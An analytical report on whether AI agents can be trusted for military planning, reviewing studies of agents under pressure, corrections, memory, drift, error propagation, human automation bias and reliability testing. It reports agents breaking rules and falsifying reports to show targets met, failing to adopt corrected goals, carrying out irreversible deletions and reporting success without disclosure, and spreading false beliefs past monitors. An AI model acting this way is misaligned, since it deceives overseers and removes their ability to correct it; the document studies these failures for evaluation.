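| Claude Opus | 4.5 → 4.7 | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| GLM | 4.6 → 5.1 | 30.4% | 25.0% |
| MiniMax | 2 → 2.7 | 42.5% | 35.9% |
| Qwen (large) | 3-Max → 3.6-Max-Preview | 35.4% | 28.8% |
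| Gemini Pro | 3.0 → 3.1 | 55.6% | 43.8% |

From older to newer models, the share of runs with a violation rose in four model families and fell in five, but only the increases for Grok and GPT were clearly larger than chance variation. The average severity of the agents' conduct fell reliably for GLM, MiniMax and Gemini. There is strong evidence that agents break rules under pressure, at least in invented office scenarios, and newer models don't reliably do better.

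This behaviour doesn't fit neatly into any of the six modes. It resembles a misread order, but the models could apparently recognise the rules and still break them. When the researchers later asked the models to judge their own runs, seven of the eleven that had broken rules rated at least 82% of their violations as unethical. For a commander, this behaviour may be worse than a simple misreading, because the falsified report shows the target as met.

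### Corrections that change too little or too much

Menon and colleagues tested whether agents accept a new goal. They had each model pursue profit for 15 simulated quarters, then changed its standing instructions to favour low emissions and ran it for ten more. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal, though the version of Sonnet that reasons at length before acting usually adopted it. The researchers didn't announce the change, so the experiment tests both whether a model notices a new order and whether it obeys it.

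Another of their experiments comes closer to an absorbed correction. The agent had instructions to favour low emissions at first and switch to profit once the fund passed a threshold. An older model, GPT-4o-mini, managed the fund until ten quarters after the switch was due, and then a newer model took over. Most of the newer models identified the right goal and put new money into profitable shares, but didn't sell the old low-emission shares. In the longest version, only GPT-5.1 consistently corrected the whole portfolio within ten quarters.

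The researchers measured the error as

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in the right shares − money in the wrong shares) / total budget

When the agent has invested everything, drift equals the share of money in the wrong place. If a fund has $90 million in the wrong shares and an agent correctly invests $10 million of new money, the agent's latest trades comply fully, but drift is still 0.9. Sahoo's correction impact ratio would also leave out the lasting effects of earlier actions if evaluators measured only an agent's new ones.

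An agent can also accept corrections too readily. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studied agents that had done a job correctly and were then falsely told they had made a mistake. The agents often admitted to mistakes they hadn't made, and some undid correct work. In tests with GPT-5.6-Sol and MiniMax-M3, a gate that blocked destructive actions until the agent cited fresh evidence or the user confirmed a second time cut over-correction by about 72%. A similar gate could protect a military plan from a mistaken officer or an impostor, but it would have to exempt orders to abort an attack, since an operator may not have time for a second confirmation.

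*When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) found that even powerful models struggle when users interrupt a long web task to correct or change it.

The evidence on absorbed corrections is partial. Newer models are better than GPT-4o-mini at recognising a changed goal, but many of them still leave the results of the old goal in place. None of these experiments shows an agent replanning to get around a correction, as the drone in the example does when it returns to the hospital car park for "route security".

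### Beliefs that survive a correction

Many agents store facts in a memory system between sessions. When a fact changes, the system often marks the old record as invalid but keeps it as history. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) loaded five such systems with a revoked policy and its replacement, then tested nine models in nine scenarios. No system enforced the revocation by default. Even when the retrieval software had access to the label marking the policy as revoked, it returned that policy and ranked it above the replacement, which led agents to take the unsafe action.

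Part of this problem looks like an ordinary defect. Shen and colleagues wrote a filter that keeps revoked records from reaching the agent, and it works with any memory system. An army could require such a filter in its contracts.

Telling an agent that a stored claim is wrong can have little effect. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) tested agents that save users' claims in their notes and rely on them in later conversations. With MiniMax-M3 running in the Hermes-Agent framework, 36.3% of later tasks in the same subject area failed when nobody corrected the claim. The failure rate fell to 33.6% after a spoken retraction, 30.3% when the agent was told to edit its notes, and 27.8% when the status of all saved claims was lowered. Results were similar in a second framework, OpenClaw. An officer who tells an agent to disregard a report may therefore need to make sure that it also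 changes the stored record.

Even deleting the record may not be enough, because the agent may already have used it in summaries and plans. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) analyses this problem mathematically. Work the agent did before a false report arrived is unaffected. But without a detailed record of which later conclusions depended on the report, none of the later work can safely be kept, and the agent has to go back to the step before the report and redo everything since. If the report arrived two hours into an eight-hour mission and was found to be false at the end, the agent would have to redo six hours of planning after the convoys had already moved.

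Corrections can also be partial or temporary. In a case from *KEEPER* (2026), an agent recorded that it was in a bathroom and that a metal pot contained an unknown substance, when it was in a kitchen and the pot was empty. The agent corrected its location but kept the claim about the pot even after observing the empty pot several more times. Later it recorded the wrong location again. This is a single case, which the researchers chose to illustrate the problem.

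There is strong evidence that stored errors survive correction. Richard and colleagues also cite Kessler and colleagues (2026), who found that an agent's earlier interpretations can persist after attempts to correct them. Much of this problem comes from how agents store and retrieve information, so a better language model alone probably won't fix it. The memory experiments don't test the more specific failure Sahoo describes, in which an agent weighs the operator's statement against its own evidence and sides with the evidence.

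### Actions that nobody can undo

*AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether agents recognise when they shouldn't act. In one case, a request that began with archiving some files escalated to mass deletion. The agent carried it out without asking for confirmation and reported success without mentioning that the deletion was permanent. In another, Gemini 3 Flash published material from an internal analysis to a mass audience, as instructed. Neither agent checked whether the user really meant the instructions it followed.

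*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) studies agents that act on incomplete information. In one experiment, agents could see that a record was linked to another, but had to call a separate tool to read the linked record. When asked how many linked records there were, 29 of the 31 agents usually answered correctly. Yet in some types of task, the rate at which agents acted without opening the linked record was up to 35 percentage points higher than the rate at which they acted when the researchers displayed it.

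Agents also often failed to tell the user about the gap. When search results showed only part of the data, 11 of the 12 agents that went ahead with a reversible action mentioned the problem in at most half of those runs. Disclosure can also come too late. In 63% of the runs in which Qwen3.5-27B made an irreversible cancellation, its final message, sent after the cancellation, mentioned that another record also matched the request. In a military version of this task, an officer would learn from such a message that the agent might already have cancelled the wrong convoy.

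More reassuringly, agents acted less often when they couldn't undo the action, so the stakes seem to influence them somewhat. The evidence is partial because these tests involve single actions, whereas Sahoo's failure mode concerns many small steps that together remove a commander's options. An agent that reliably asks before deleting a database might still release three tankers one after another. It is unclear whether newer models pause more often.

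### Drift on long tasks

An agent that works unattended for hours may gradually change its goal. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) introduced the share-trading simulation that Menon and colleagues later used. Each agent received a goal, either profit or low emissions, and then read news articles and emails that pressed for the opposite without ordering it to change its goal. The study's drift score is the fall in the share of the budget that the agent invested according to its goal, compared with a run without pressure. A fall from 80% to 60%, for example, gives a score of 0.2.

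When the researchers stated the goal plainly, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for a profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for a low-emissions goal. Agents drifted much less when the researchers added that this was their "one and only goal". With that addition, the best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), but all four models drifted to some degree. The researchers found evidence that agents become more likely to copy patterns in the record of a task as that record grows.

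When Menon and colleagues repeated the 30-quarter test with newer models and an even more explicit goal, the newer models all stayed at zero drift apart from small fluctuations. Only GPT-4o-mini, included for comparison, drifted. This is the clearest improvement between generations in any of these experiments. But war plans can't always be reduced to a single goal, and an agent that ignores everything except its goal may also ignore evidence that the goal no longer makes sense.

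Mistakes can also stay hidden for several steps in long tasks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced errors through the records of failed runs and found a median of five recorded steps between the original error and the first visible symptom. In a separate collection of failures, invented facts usually became apparent within about five steps, but misread observations took a median of 8.5. If an agent misread an image of a vehicle, a supervisor watching for symptoms might notice the error only after the agent had planned a strike on the vehicle.

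These results are good evidence that an agent's goals and beliefs can change while nobody is watching. They are only partial evidence for the failure mode, which also depends on what the operator believes, so a full test requires people as well as agents.

### Errors that spread through a group

Newer models resisted drift less well when they took over from another agent. Menon and colleagues let GPT-4o-mini drift for 30 quarters and then handed its record to newer models. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had shown no drift on their own, generally continued in the wrong direction. Models that reason at length did better, but only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the goal.

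The effect was weaker in a simulated emergency room, where agents had to put insured patients first despite pressure to treat the sickest first. Almost all the newer models recovered after taking over from GPT-4o-mini. The researchers suspect that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. Military planning seems closer to managing a portfolio, since earlier decisions have already committed resources.

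Agents also pass errors to each other in messages. In the failures that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* traced, an agent typically formed a false belief and sent it to another agent, and then one of the two acted on it. The evidence needed to catch the error was often available. In failed runs of Magentic-One, a system in which one agent directs several others, 90% of the records contained contradicting evidence that no agent used. The system detected a problem in 41% of these runs but did not respond effectively. Adding a monitoring agent may therefore achieve little unless its warnings can stop the others.

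Two papers propose ways to measure this spread. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) calculates a ratio for a chain of agents that is below 1 when errors fade along the chain and above 1 when they grow. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes how a group can settle on a false consensus after agents repeatedly reuse one another's output. According to Richard and colleagues, whether an error grows or fades depends more on how the agents are connected than on the error itself. They also cite Cemri and colleagues (2025) on a different failure, in which the agents' outputs are individually valid but contradict one another. For example, a supply plan and a strike plan might assume different start times.

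These tests provide fairly strong evidence that false beliefs and bad habits spread between agents. They provide no evidence for the spiral that Sahoo describes, in which agents mistake one another for compromised and stop accepting the operator's commands. Better models may reduce inherited errors, but one weak model in a group can still pass its mistakes to stronger ones.

### Capability is not dependability

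AI agents have become much more capable over the same period. The evaluation group METR measures this by a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. METR estimates how long skilled people need for each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, records how often the model completes each one, and fits a curve to the results. In the METR report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours in November 2026. It was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

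A 27-hour horizon therefore means that the model fails about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person 27 hours. The horizon for more reliable work is much shorter. Suppose the chance of success on a task of *t* hours is 1/(1 + *t*/27). The model would then succeed 80% of the time on tasks of 6.75 hours and 99% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes. A real curve could be steeper or flatter, and the few failures on very short tasks may have different causes from those on long ones.

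The 27-hour figure is uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an analysis by a pseudonymous blogger, found that the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3 if the estimates of how long people need for the tasks are systematically wrong by as much as people differ from one another. The 27 hours could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. The analysis also found that the doubling time barely changes under different assumptions about how long people need.

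METR's tasks also differ from military work. METR's own researchers acknowledged, as Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph*, that their original tasks could be scored automatically, involved no other agents, rarely required careful use of limited resources and seldom penalized mistakes. A headquarters can't score its plans automatically, and it faces an enemy who exploits mistakes. Witkin goes further, arguing that the measure reveals almost nothing of substance. That seems too strong, because the measure does track large gains on one kind of work.

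Agents do worse on the real research tasks that OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes. In October 2026, by OpenAI's estimate, they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Success also depended on the kind of work. Agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. OpenAI and METR measure success differently, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a buyer shouldn't assume a time horizon measured on one kind of work holds for another.

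A success rate also leaves out how an agent succeeds or fails. Stopping to ask for help and sending aircraft to the wrong town both count as failures. The agent that overwrote 25 patients' records could count as a success if the scorer looked only at how many patients it invited. A more capable agent might find more ways to meet a goal by breaking a rule. To judge whether an agent is dependable, an army would need to know how often each harmful kind of failure occurs under the conditions in which it plans to use the agent.

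Those conditions made a large difference in Li and colleagues' tests. Two scenarios involved almost the same task, checking whether experimental data met a statistical threshold and writing a report. Models broke the rules in 66.7% of runs when the report was for a journal submission, often by manipulating the data, but in only 4.5% when it was for a grant renewal. If the purpose of a report can make that much difference, an army can't assume that a model which follows rules in office work will follow them when it plans strikes. The army would have to repeat the tests with its own orders, tools and data, and again for each new version, since the newer Grok and GPT models broke rules more often than the ones they replaced.

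## Experiments on the people who supervise military AI

Armies expect human supervisors to catch the mistakes that testing misses. To measure how well people do this, researchers give volunteers advice that is sometimes wrong and record how often they follow it.

### Cadets, civilians and unidentified aircraft

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants saw pictures of aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether each one was friendly or hostile from its wings and tail. An adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an algorithm or a human analyst, whether they described it as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether its advice was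 correct.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in untimed practice | 77% | 52% |
| Answers changed after advice | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Changed when the adviser was well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Wrong AI advice followed (share of easier rounds with AI advice) | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Answer kept after correct AI advice (same rounds) | 44.4% | 45.1% |

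The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public. The paper's summary tables list higher rates, 14% and 23%, for what seems to be the same measure, without explanation, but the ratio between the groups is similar. About half of the AI's advice was correct, so the figures for following wrong advice understate the risk when the AI errs. The researchers estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

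Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, meaning it matched the adviser's reliability more closely than the public's did. The cadets paid attention to how well tested the adviser was, while the public hardly did. The cadets were more enthusiastic than the public about AI's benefits but less inclined to think it more accurate than people. But in this experiment a "well-tested" adviser was wrong as often as any other, so paying attention to the label was sensible but couldn't improve anyone's score.

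The reason the cadets did better is less clear. People who can't do a task have good reason to take advice, and the public scored 52% in practice, barely better than guessing between two possible answers. But the gap between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, trust in AI and background in AI. Background in AI did not itself predict who followed wrong advice, which weakens the theory that the academy's AI teaching protected the cadets. The groups also differed in other ways. The public sample came from nine countries in 2022, and the cadets came from one American academy in 2025, after three more years of exposure to AI tools.

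The conditions were far from those of combat. The cadets spent a median of 12 minutes on a survey for a tiny amount of course credit, without fatigue or danger. The design also tests only whether people follow bad advice, not whether they would act when the software wrongly gives no warning. Failing to act in that situation is the error that a supervisor on the loop most needs to avoid.

### Rejecting correct advice

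Supervisors can also reject correct advice, an error psychologists call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues report that it was far more common than automation bias in both groups, occurring in about 45% of rounds, and that the cadets did no better than the public.

This figure seems too high. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so about 524 rounds should have included it. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI confirmed a cadet's correct answer and the cadet kept it.

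A rough estimate can adjust for how often correct advice contradicted each group's initial answers. If half of the 516 rounds had correct advice, the cadets changed their answers in 29 of those 258. If their initial answers were right as often as in practice, the AI would have contradicted them in about 59 of those rounds, so they accepted about half of its valid corrections. The same estimate for the public is 78 out of 382, or about a fifth. Both estimates assume that the practice scores carry over to harder, timed rounds. If they are even roughly right, the cadets were also better than the public at accepting good advice.

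Algorithm aversion can be deadly. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected their combat system's correct identification of an airliner and shot it down. Kahn argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (2025) that human intervention sometimes adds risk. The US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the right angle and manual corrections make a crash more likely. Pilots are right to defer to the computer here, but catapult launches are all much alike, whereas targeting software has to deal with an enemy who tries to make each case different.

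### A little knowledge of AI

The public sample in the West Point study came from a larger experiment. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave the same task to 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. They expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to trust it too much, and people who knew a lot to fall in between.

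Overall, participants changed 23% of their answers after advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, rose to a peak of 25%, and fell to 16% for those with the most. The curve has the predicted shape, but it measures reliance on AI, which is not always a mistake because it includes switches to correct answers. The estimate for people with the most background is also uncertain, since only 25 participants answered both questions about AI fully correctly.

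Skill at the task had an effect of similar size. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect practice score. Overall, people changed their answers about three percentage points more often in harder rounds, which gave them less time and hid more of the aircraft. An army that wants sceptical supervisors might therefore gain as much from teaching them to recognise aircraft as from teaching them about AI.

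### Reversing a decision to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed participants images of children and of the damage from a drone strike to make the stakes of a simulated drone mission feel serious. In each of the mission's 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, marked as showing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark. Participants identified the missing mark from memory, heard a robot agree or disagree, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot agreed or disagreed at random.

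When the robot disagreed with them, 135 students reversed their decision about whether to kill in 61.9% of cases, and 423 adults online did so in 66.7%. The students' accuracy at telling enemies from civilians fell from 72.1% to 53.8%, and the online group's fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. Both groups deferred this often even though the robot had told them it could make mistakes.

The students did keep some of their own judgment. They reversed 58.3% of the identifications the robot disagreed with. If they had reversed right and wrong answers equally often, their accuracy would have dropped to about 46%. It stayed higher because they were more likely to abandon wrong answers than right ones. (The same calculation gives the online group an accuracy of at least 45%, so its reported 41.3% is hard to explain.) Participants in both experiments were also less willing to switch from "civilian" to "enemy"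 than from "enemy" to "civilian".

These rates look much worse than those at West Point, but they aren't directly comparable, because Holbrook and colleagues counted only the cases in which the robot disagreed. The cadets could also check an aircraft against a guide, whereas Holbrook's participants couldn't look at the marked image again and never learned which of their earlier answers had been right. Their confidence averaged about 55%, so they had some reason to defer to a machine that said it was built to process such images. Holbrook's experiments are good evidence that people rely heavily on an unproven adviser when they are unsure and can't check. Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not resemble real military procedures. An analyst who can reopen the drone footage is probably in a position closer to the cadets', while one who gets a single glimpse of a moving truck is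 closer to that of Holbrook's participants.

### Out of the loop

Someone who supervises an agent for hours also has to stay ready to take over. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from specialists' knowledge. When the system failed, people who had lost track of the situation took longer to make decisions. Endsley and Kiris thought people most likely lost track because automation had turned them from active problem-solvers into passive recipients of answers. People who kept more control over the task lost less awareness of the situation.

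*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) reports a related benefit from an experiment with pilots. A computer either located, identified and attacked a target by itself or left the pilot to release the weapon. Pilots who kept control of the weapon responded faster on a separate monitoring task. The pilots flew least accurately with no automation.

Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 such experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis. They calculated a rank correlation for each between the degree of automation and people's performance, which is 1 if performance always rises with more automation and −1 if it always falls. The average was 0.51 for routine work and −0.34 for taking over after the automation failed. Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. People's awareness of the situation also tended to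 decline with more automation, with an average correlation of −0.29.

The trade-off looked steepest where software went from analysing information to choosing an action. In the experiments that tested this change, the averages were 0.68 for routine work and −0.90 for recovery, though the second figure rests on only two experiments. A military equivalent would be going from software that outlines vehicles on a drone image to an agent that proposes which vehicle to attack. Onnasch and colleagues advise designers who worry about recovery to keep people involved in choosing and carrying out actions.

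Jamieson and Skraaning object in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that these results are weak evidence about skilled work. Only four of the 18 experiments included participants who weren't students, and only two of those four used military personnel. The four show no consistent trade-off, but only one, which used air traffic controllers, measured recovery from a complete breakdown, and it found no effect. Jamieson and Skraaning later tested for the trade-off with expert operators in a full-scale nuclear simulator, and reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020) that they found none.

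Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that weaknesses in the simulation and its measures limited this conclusion. Their critics stood by the conclusion in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020).

The lumberjack effect seems well supported for students doing simple tasks but unsettled for experts. Even if nuclear operators don't show the effect, drone crews may. Nuclear operators spend years with a plant that changes slowly, while an army may update an agent's model every few months and put newly trained soldiers in charge of it.

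### Why better software can weaken supervision

A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. Checking feels like wasted effort when the answer is nearly always right. In *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, Endsley describes a similar problem as the automation conundrum: the more reliable the automation, the less prepared its supervisors are to take over.

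Better software can still lead to fewer bad strikes, even if it makes the person supervising it much worse at catching errors. Suppose a program makes 100 recommendations, 10 of them wrong, and an alert officer catches eight of the errors, so two get through. After an upgrade, only one recommendation in 100 is wrong, but the officer has relaxed and catches just 20% of errors, so an average of 0.8 get through.

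A program's accuracy in quiet conditions could leave a headquarters more exposed to deception. If an enemy learns to fool the upgraded program and its errors return to 10 in 100, an officer who still catches 20% of them misses eight, four times as many as before the upgrade. The officer may also take a while to notice the change. At 40 recommendations a shift and one error in 1,000, an officer would see an error only once every 25 shifts and get little practice at spotting them.

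### What helps

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) recommends training, better design and better procedures, but there is less evidence for each than the recommendations suggest.

The study of cadets can't separate the effect of training, the usual explanation for their results, from the effect of selection, because nobody assigned cadets to training at random. A more specific idea is to let people experience an automation failure before they use the system for real. Earlier research found that doing so changes how people work with automation, but none of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis included this step.

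Studies of whether it helps to explain an AI's recommendations have produced contradictory results. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviews studies of software that gives reasons for its recommendations. In some, users considered a recommendation for longer when they were shown the evidence against it, but in another this only added to their workload. One study found that model cards, which describe a model's training data and known biases, reduced automation bias, but others found no effect. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, concluded that the most effective designs make users check the output for themselves, and that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

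Domain experts may need less help, since they can often judge the raw data directly. But Ziadeh and Knoche report that studies disagree about whether experts show automation bias, even when the software plays much the same role. One study found it and another found little sign of it. Expertise also helps only if the experts see the raw data. An experienced imagery analyst who receives only a list of coordinates has no more information to judge than a novice would.

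None of the three experiments with military scenarios tested a display that showed a confidence level for each recommendation. The closest thing was the label describing an adviser as well tested or still in testing, which influenced the cadets but hardly affected members of the public of the same age. The robot's general warning that it could be wrong didn't stop most of Holbrook's participants from deferring to it. According to slides from NASA's engineering academy, transparency about what the automation is doing can reduce the problems that follow a failure. A commander probably needs to know which recommendation is doubtful, and a warning that applies equally to all of them doesn't identify it.

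Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the machine's advice, or showing the advice only on request. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which similar measures reduced overtrust in a program for planning healthy meals. But Holbrook's participants had already answered before the robot spoke, and most of them still deferred to it when it disagreed. Answering first is apparently not enough to prevent overtrust when people can't go back and check their answer.

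Procedures may matter more than any of this. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standing orders tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from the organisation, not from operator bias. Better training for individual officers wouldn't prevent those errors.

### From the laboratory to a commander under fire

These experiments show that people do tend to defer to machines, and that this tendency varies with skill, confidence and the chance to check. They don't show how often a tired commander under fire would approve a bad target, or even whether the pressure would make the commander more or less likely to defer. Ziadeh and Knoche report that overloaded users sometimes defer to the software to save effort and sometimes stop using it, and that nobody yet understands why. The crew of the Vincennes, under extreme stress, rejected its system's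 correct output, while Patriot crews in 2003 accepted incorrect output.

Evidence from serving operators is scarce. Kahn and colleagues describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and their participants had not yet become officers. The meta-analysis includes two experiments with military personnel, both on managing drones. One tested Air Force staff who were new to the task, and the other used a futuristic scenario. Other research collects opinions, such as the survey of more than 100 practitioners in *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026). It covers the opportunities and risks of military AI, but a survey can't measure how often those practitioners would miss an error. Kahn and colleagues call for similar experiments with sergeants, mid-career officers and other branches of the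 armed forces, and suggest testing teams as well as individuals.

Armies could collect better evidence during exercises by planting known errors among a system's recommendations and recording how many the staff catch. They would need to plant many errors, because a staff that caught eight out of ten could plausibly have a true catch rate anywhere from 44% to 97%.

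## How much testing a claim of battlefield reliability needs

Small samples are an even bigger problem for weapons testers. To claim that a drone attacks the wrong target less than once in 1,000 attempts, they need about 3,000 trials without a mistake, and the claim then holds only for conditions like those of the trials.

### Three divided by the number of trials

Suppose a drone has a fixed chance *p* of attacking the wrong vehicle on each flight, and that the flights are independent. Its chance of avoiding this mistake is 1 − *p* on one flight and (1 − *p*)^*n* on *n* flights in a row. If *p* is 1 in 10, the drone has a 59% chance (0.9^5) of completing five flights without a mistake, so five clean flights are not enough to rule out an error rate that high. Its chance of completing 29 flights without a mistake is less than 5%.

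Statisticians conventionally rule out a failure rate when it would have produced the clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out is the 95% upper bound, which solves

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms turns the power into a multiplication, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. That leaves *np* ≈ 3, or

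*p* ≈ 3/*n*

For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the shortcut gives 3,000 trials. The exact calculation, ln 0.05/ln 0.999, gives 2,994.2, so testers need 2,995.

| Claimed failure rate | Clean trials needed | Time at five trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 10 | 29 | 6 days |
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 | 2 months |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1.6 years |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 16.4 years |

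The 95% means that a drone that fails once in 1,000 flights would pass this test 5% of the time. The chance that a particular drone is reliable enough is a different number, because it also depends on how reliable such drones usually are.

A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is not too strict a standard. US Central Command claimed to have struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 campaign against Iran, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*. A weapon that errs on average once in 1,000 attacks would have a 63% chance of making at least one wrong strike if it carried out 1,000 attacks that day.

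A drone that is more reliable than claimed can still fail this test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 2,000, half the claimed rate, it has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a mistake. After one mistake, the testers need about 4,740 trials in total to support the same claim. If engineers change the software to fix the fault, they have strictly speaking built a new drone, and the count of trials starts again from zero.

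Testers can try to fly less by counting each identification as a trial, but identifications from the same flight aren't independent. If a drone films 30 vehicles on a road, they share the same light, weather and camera, so a fault that affects one identification probably affects others. That means 100 such flights provide less evidence than 3,000 independent trials. Trials of an agent with a memory aren't independent either, because one trial can influence the next.

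Engineers can accept a new fuse after far fewer tests because they already understand the physics of its parts. Prior knowledge is a much weaker reason to reduce testing for agents built on language models because, as Richard and colleagues point out, evaluators have to rely mainly on watching what a model does with selected inputs.

### The same sum for cars

*Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, is the classic statement of the problem. It calculates how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are safe. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have a death rate no higher than that, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. This would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

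That figure assumes the cars never kill anyone. If they do, testers have to estimate a rate, which takes much longer. The margin of error on a count of *x* rare events is roughly 1.96 × √*x*, or 1.96/√*x* as a share of the count. For a margin of 20%, *x* has to be about 96. At the fatality rate of human drivers, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach 96 deaths, which would take about 400 years. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving cannot prove the cars safe before they go on sale. They also observe that better cars are harder to assess because they fail less often.

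Weapons testers have two further disadvantages. Kalra and Paddock could compare the cars with detailed statistics on human drivers, but no comparable public figure exists for how often soldiers attack the wrong vehicle. Companies can also test cars on the roads their customers will use, while an army has to simulate a war that may not have started.

### Fifty steps

A planning agent can go wrong at many points in a mission. If it gets each step right 99% of the time and the steps are independent, it will complete a 50-step mission without an error about 60% of the time (0.99^50).

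| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90.4% | 60.5% | 13.4% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 95.1% | 81.9% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98.0% |

To fail fewer than one in 1,000 missions of 50 steps each, the agent must get fewer than about one in 50,000 steps wrong. By the 3/*n* rule, showing this takes about 150,000 steps without an error, or 3,000 missions' worth. Testing the steps separately may be cheaper, but it takes just as many steps.

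In practice, the steps of a mission affect one another. An agent that notices and repairs half its mistakes in time would complete 78% of the 50-step missions instead of 60%. But as Richard and colleagues note, each output in a chain becomes the next input, so variation over a whole mission differs from the variation testers measured on single outputs. Suppose an agent misreads the name of a town in the first report, then plans a supply route to the wrong town without making another error. A tester who scored each step on its own would give it 49 out of 50, or 98%, even though the mission failed completely.

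### Conditions that nobody sampled

The 3/*n* rule also assumes that the trials are a random sample of the situations the weapon will meet. Suppose they cover only 95% of combat situations, and the other 5% involve something that never occurred at the range, such as thick smoke from burning fuel. After 3,000 clean trials, the failure rate in the familiar situations is at most about 0.1%. In the unfamiliar ones it could be anything up to 100%. The worst case overall is

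0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 100% ≈ 5.1%

This is 51 times the failure rate that the trials seemed to support. Ten times as many trials of the same kind would lower the overall limit only to 5.01%, because they would reduce the 0.1% but not the part due to smoke. Sixty trials in smoke without a failure would limit the failure rate there to about 5% and the overall rate to about 0.35%, but testers would first have to think of testing in smoke. (Combining two 95% bounds reduces the overall confidence, but not below 90%.)

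The worst case assumes that a drone fails every time it meets something new, which is probably too pessimistic. If it fails in a tenth of unfamiliar situations, the overall failure rate is at most about 0.6%. That is still six times the rate originally claimed, and the trials provide no evidence that the drone would fail in only a tenth of those situations.

An enemy can reduce a drone's reliability more than an unlucky change in the weather can. Suppose a drone never recognises trucks under one pattern of netting, and the pattern would turn up by chance in one encounter out of 10,000. A test of 3,000 random encounters would have a 74% chance of missing this weakness. The weakness would hardly matter if the pattern stayed that rare, but an enemy who discovered it could put the netting on half its trucks, and the drone would then fail in half its encounters.

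Random sampling can't put an upper limit on the failure rate in combat, because the enemy decides how common the weak cases are. Testers can respond by searching for weak cases themselves, as a hostile engineer would, and this is probably the best use of their time. But a search that finds nothing doesn't establish a failure rate, only that these testers found no weakness with the time and skill they had.

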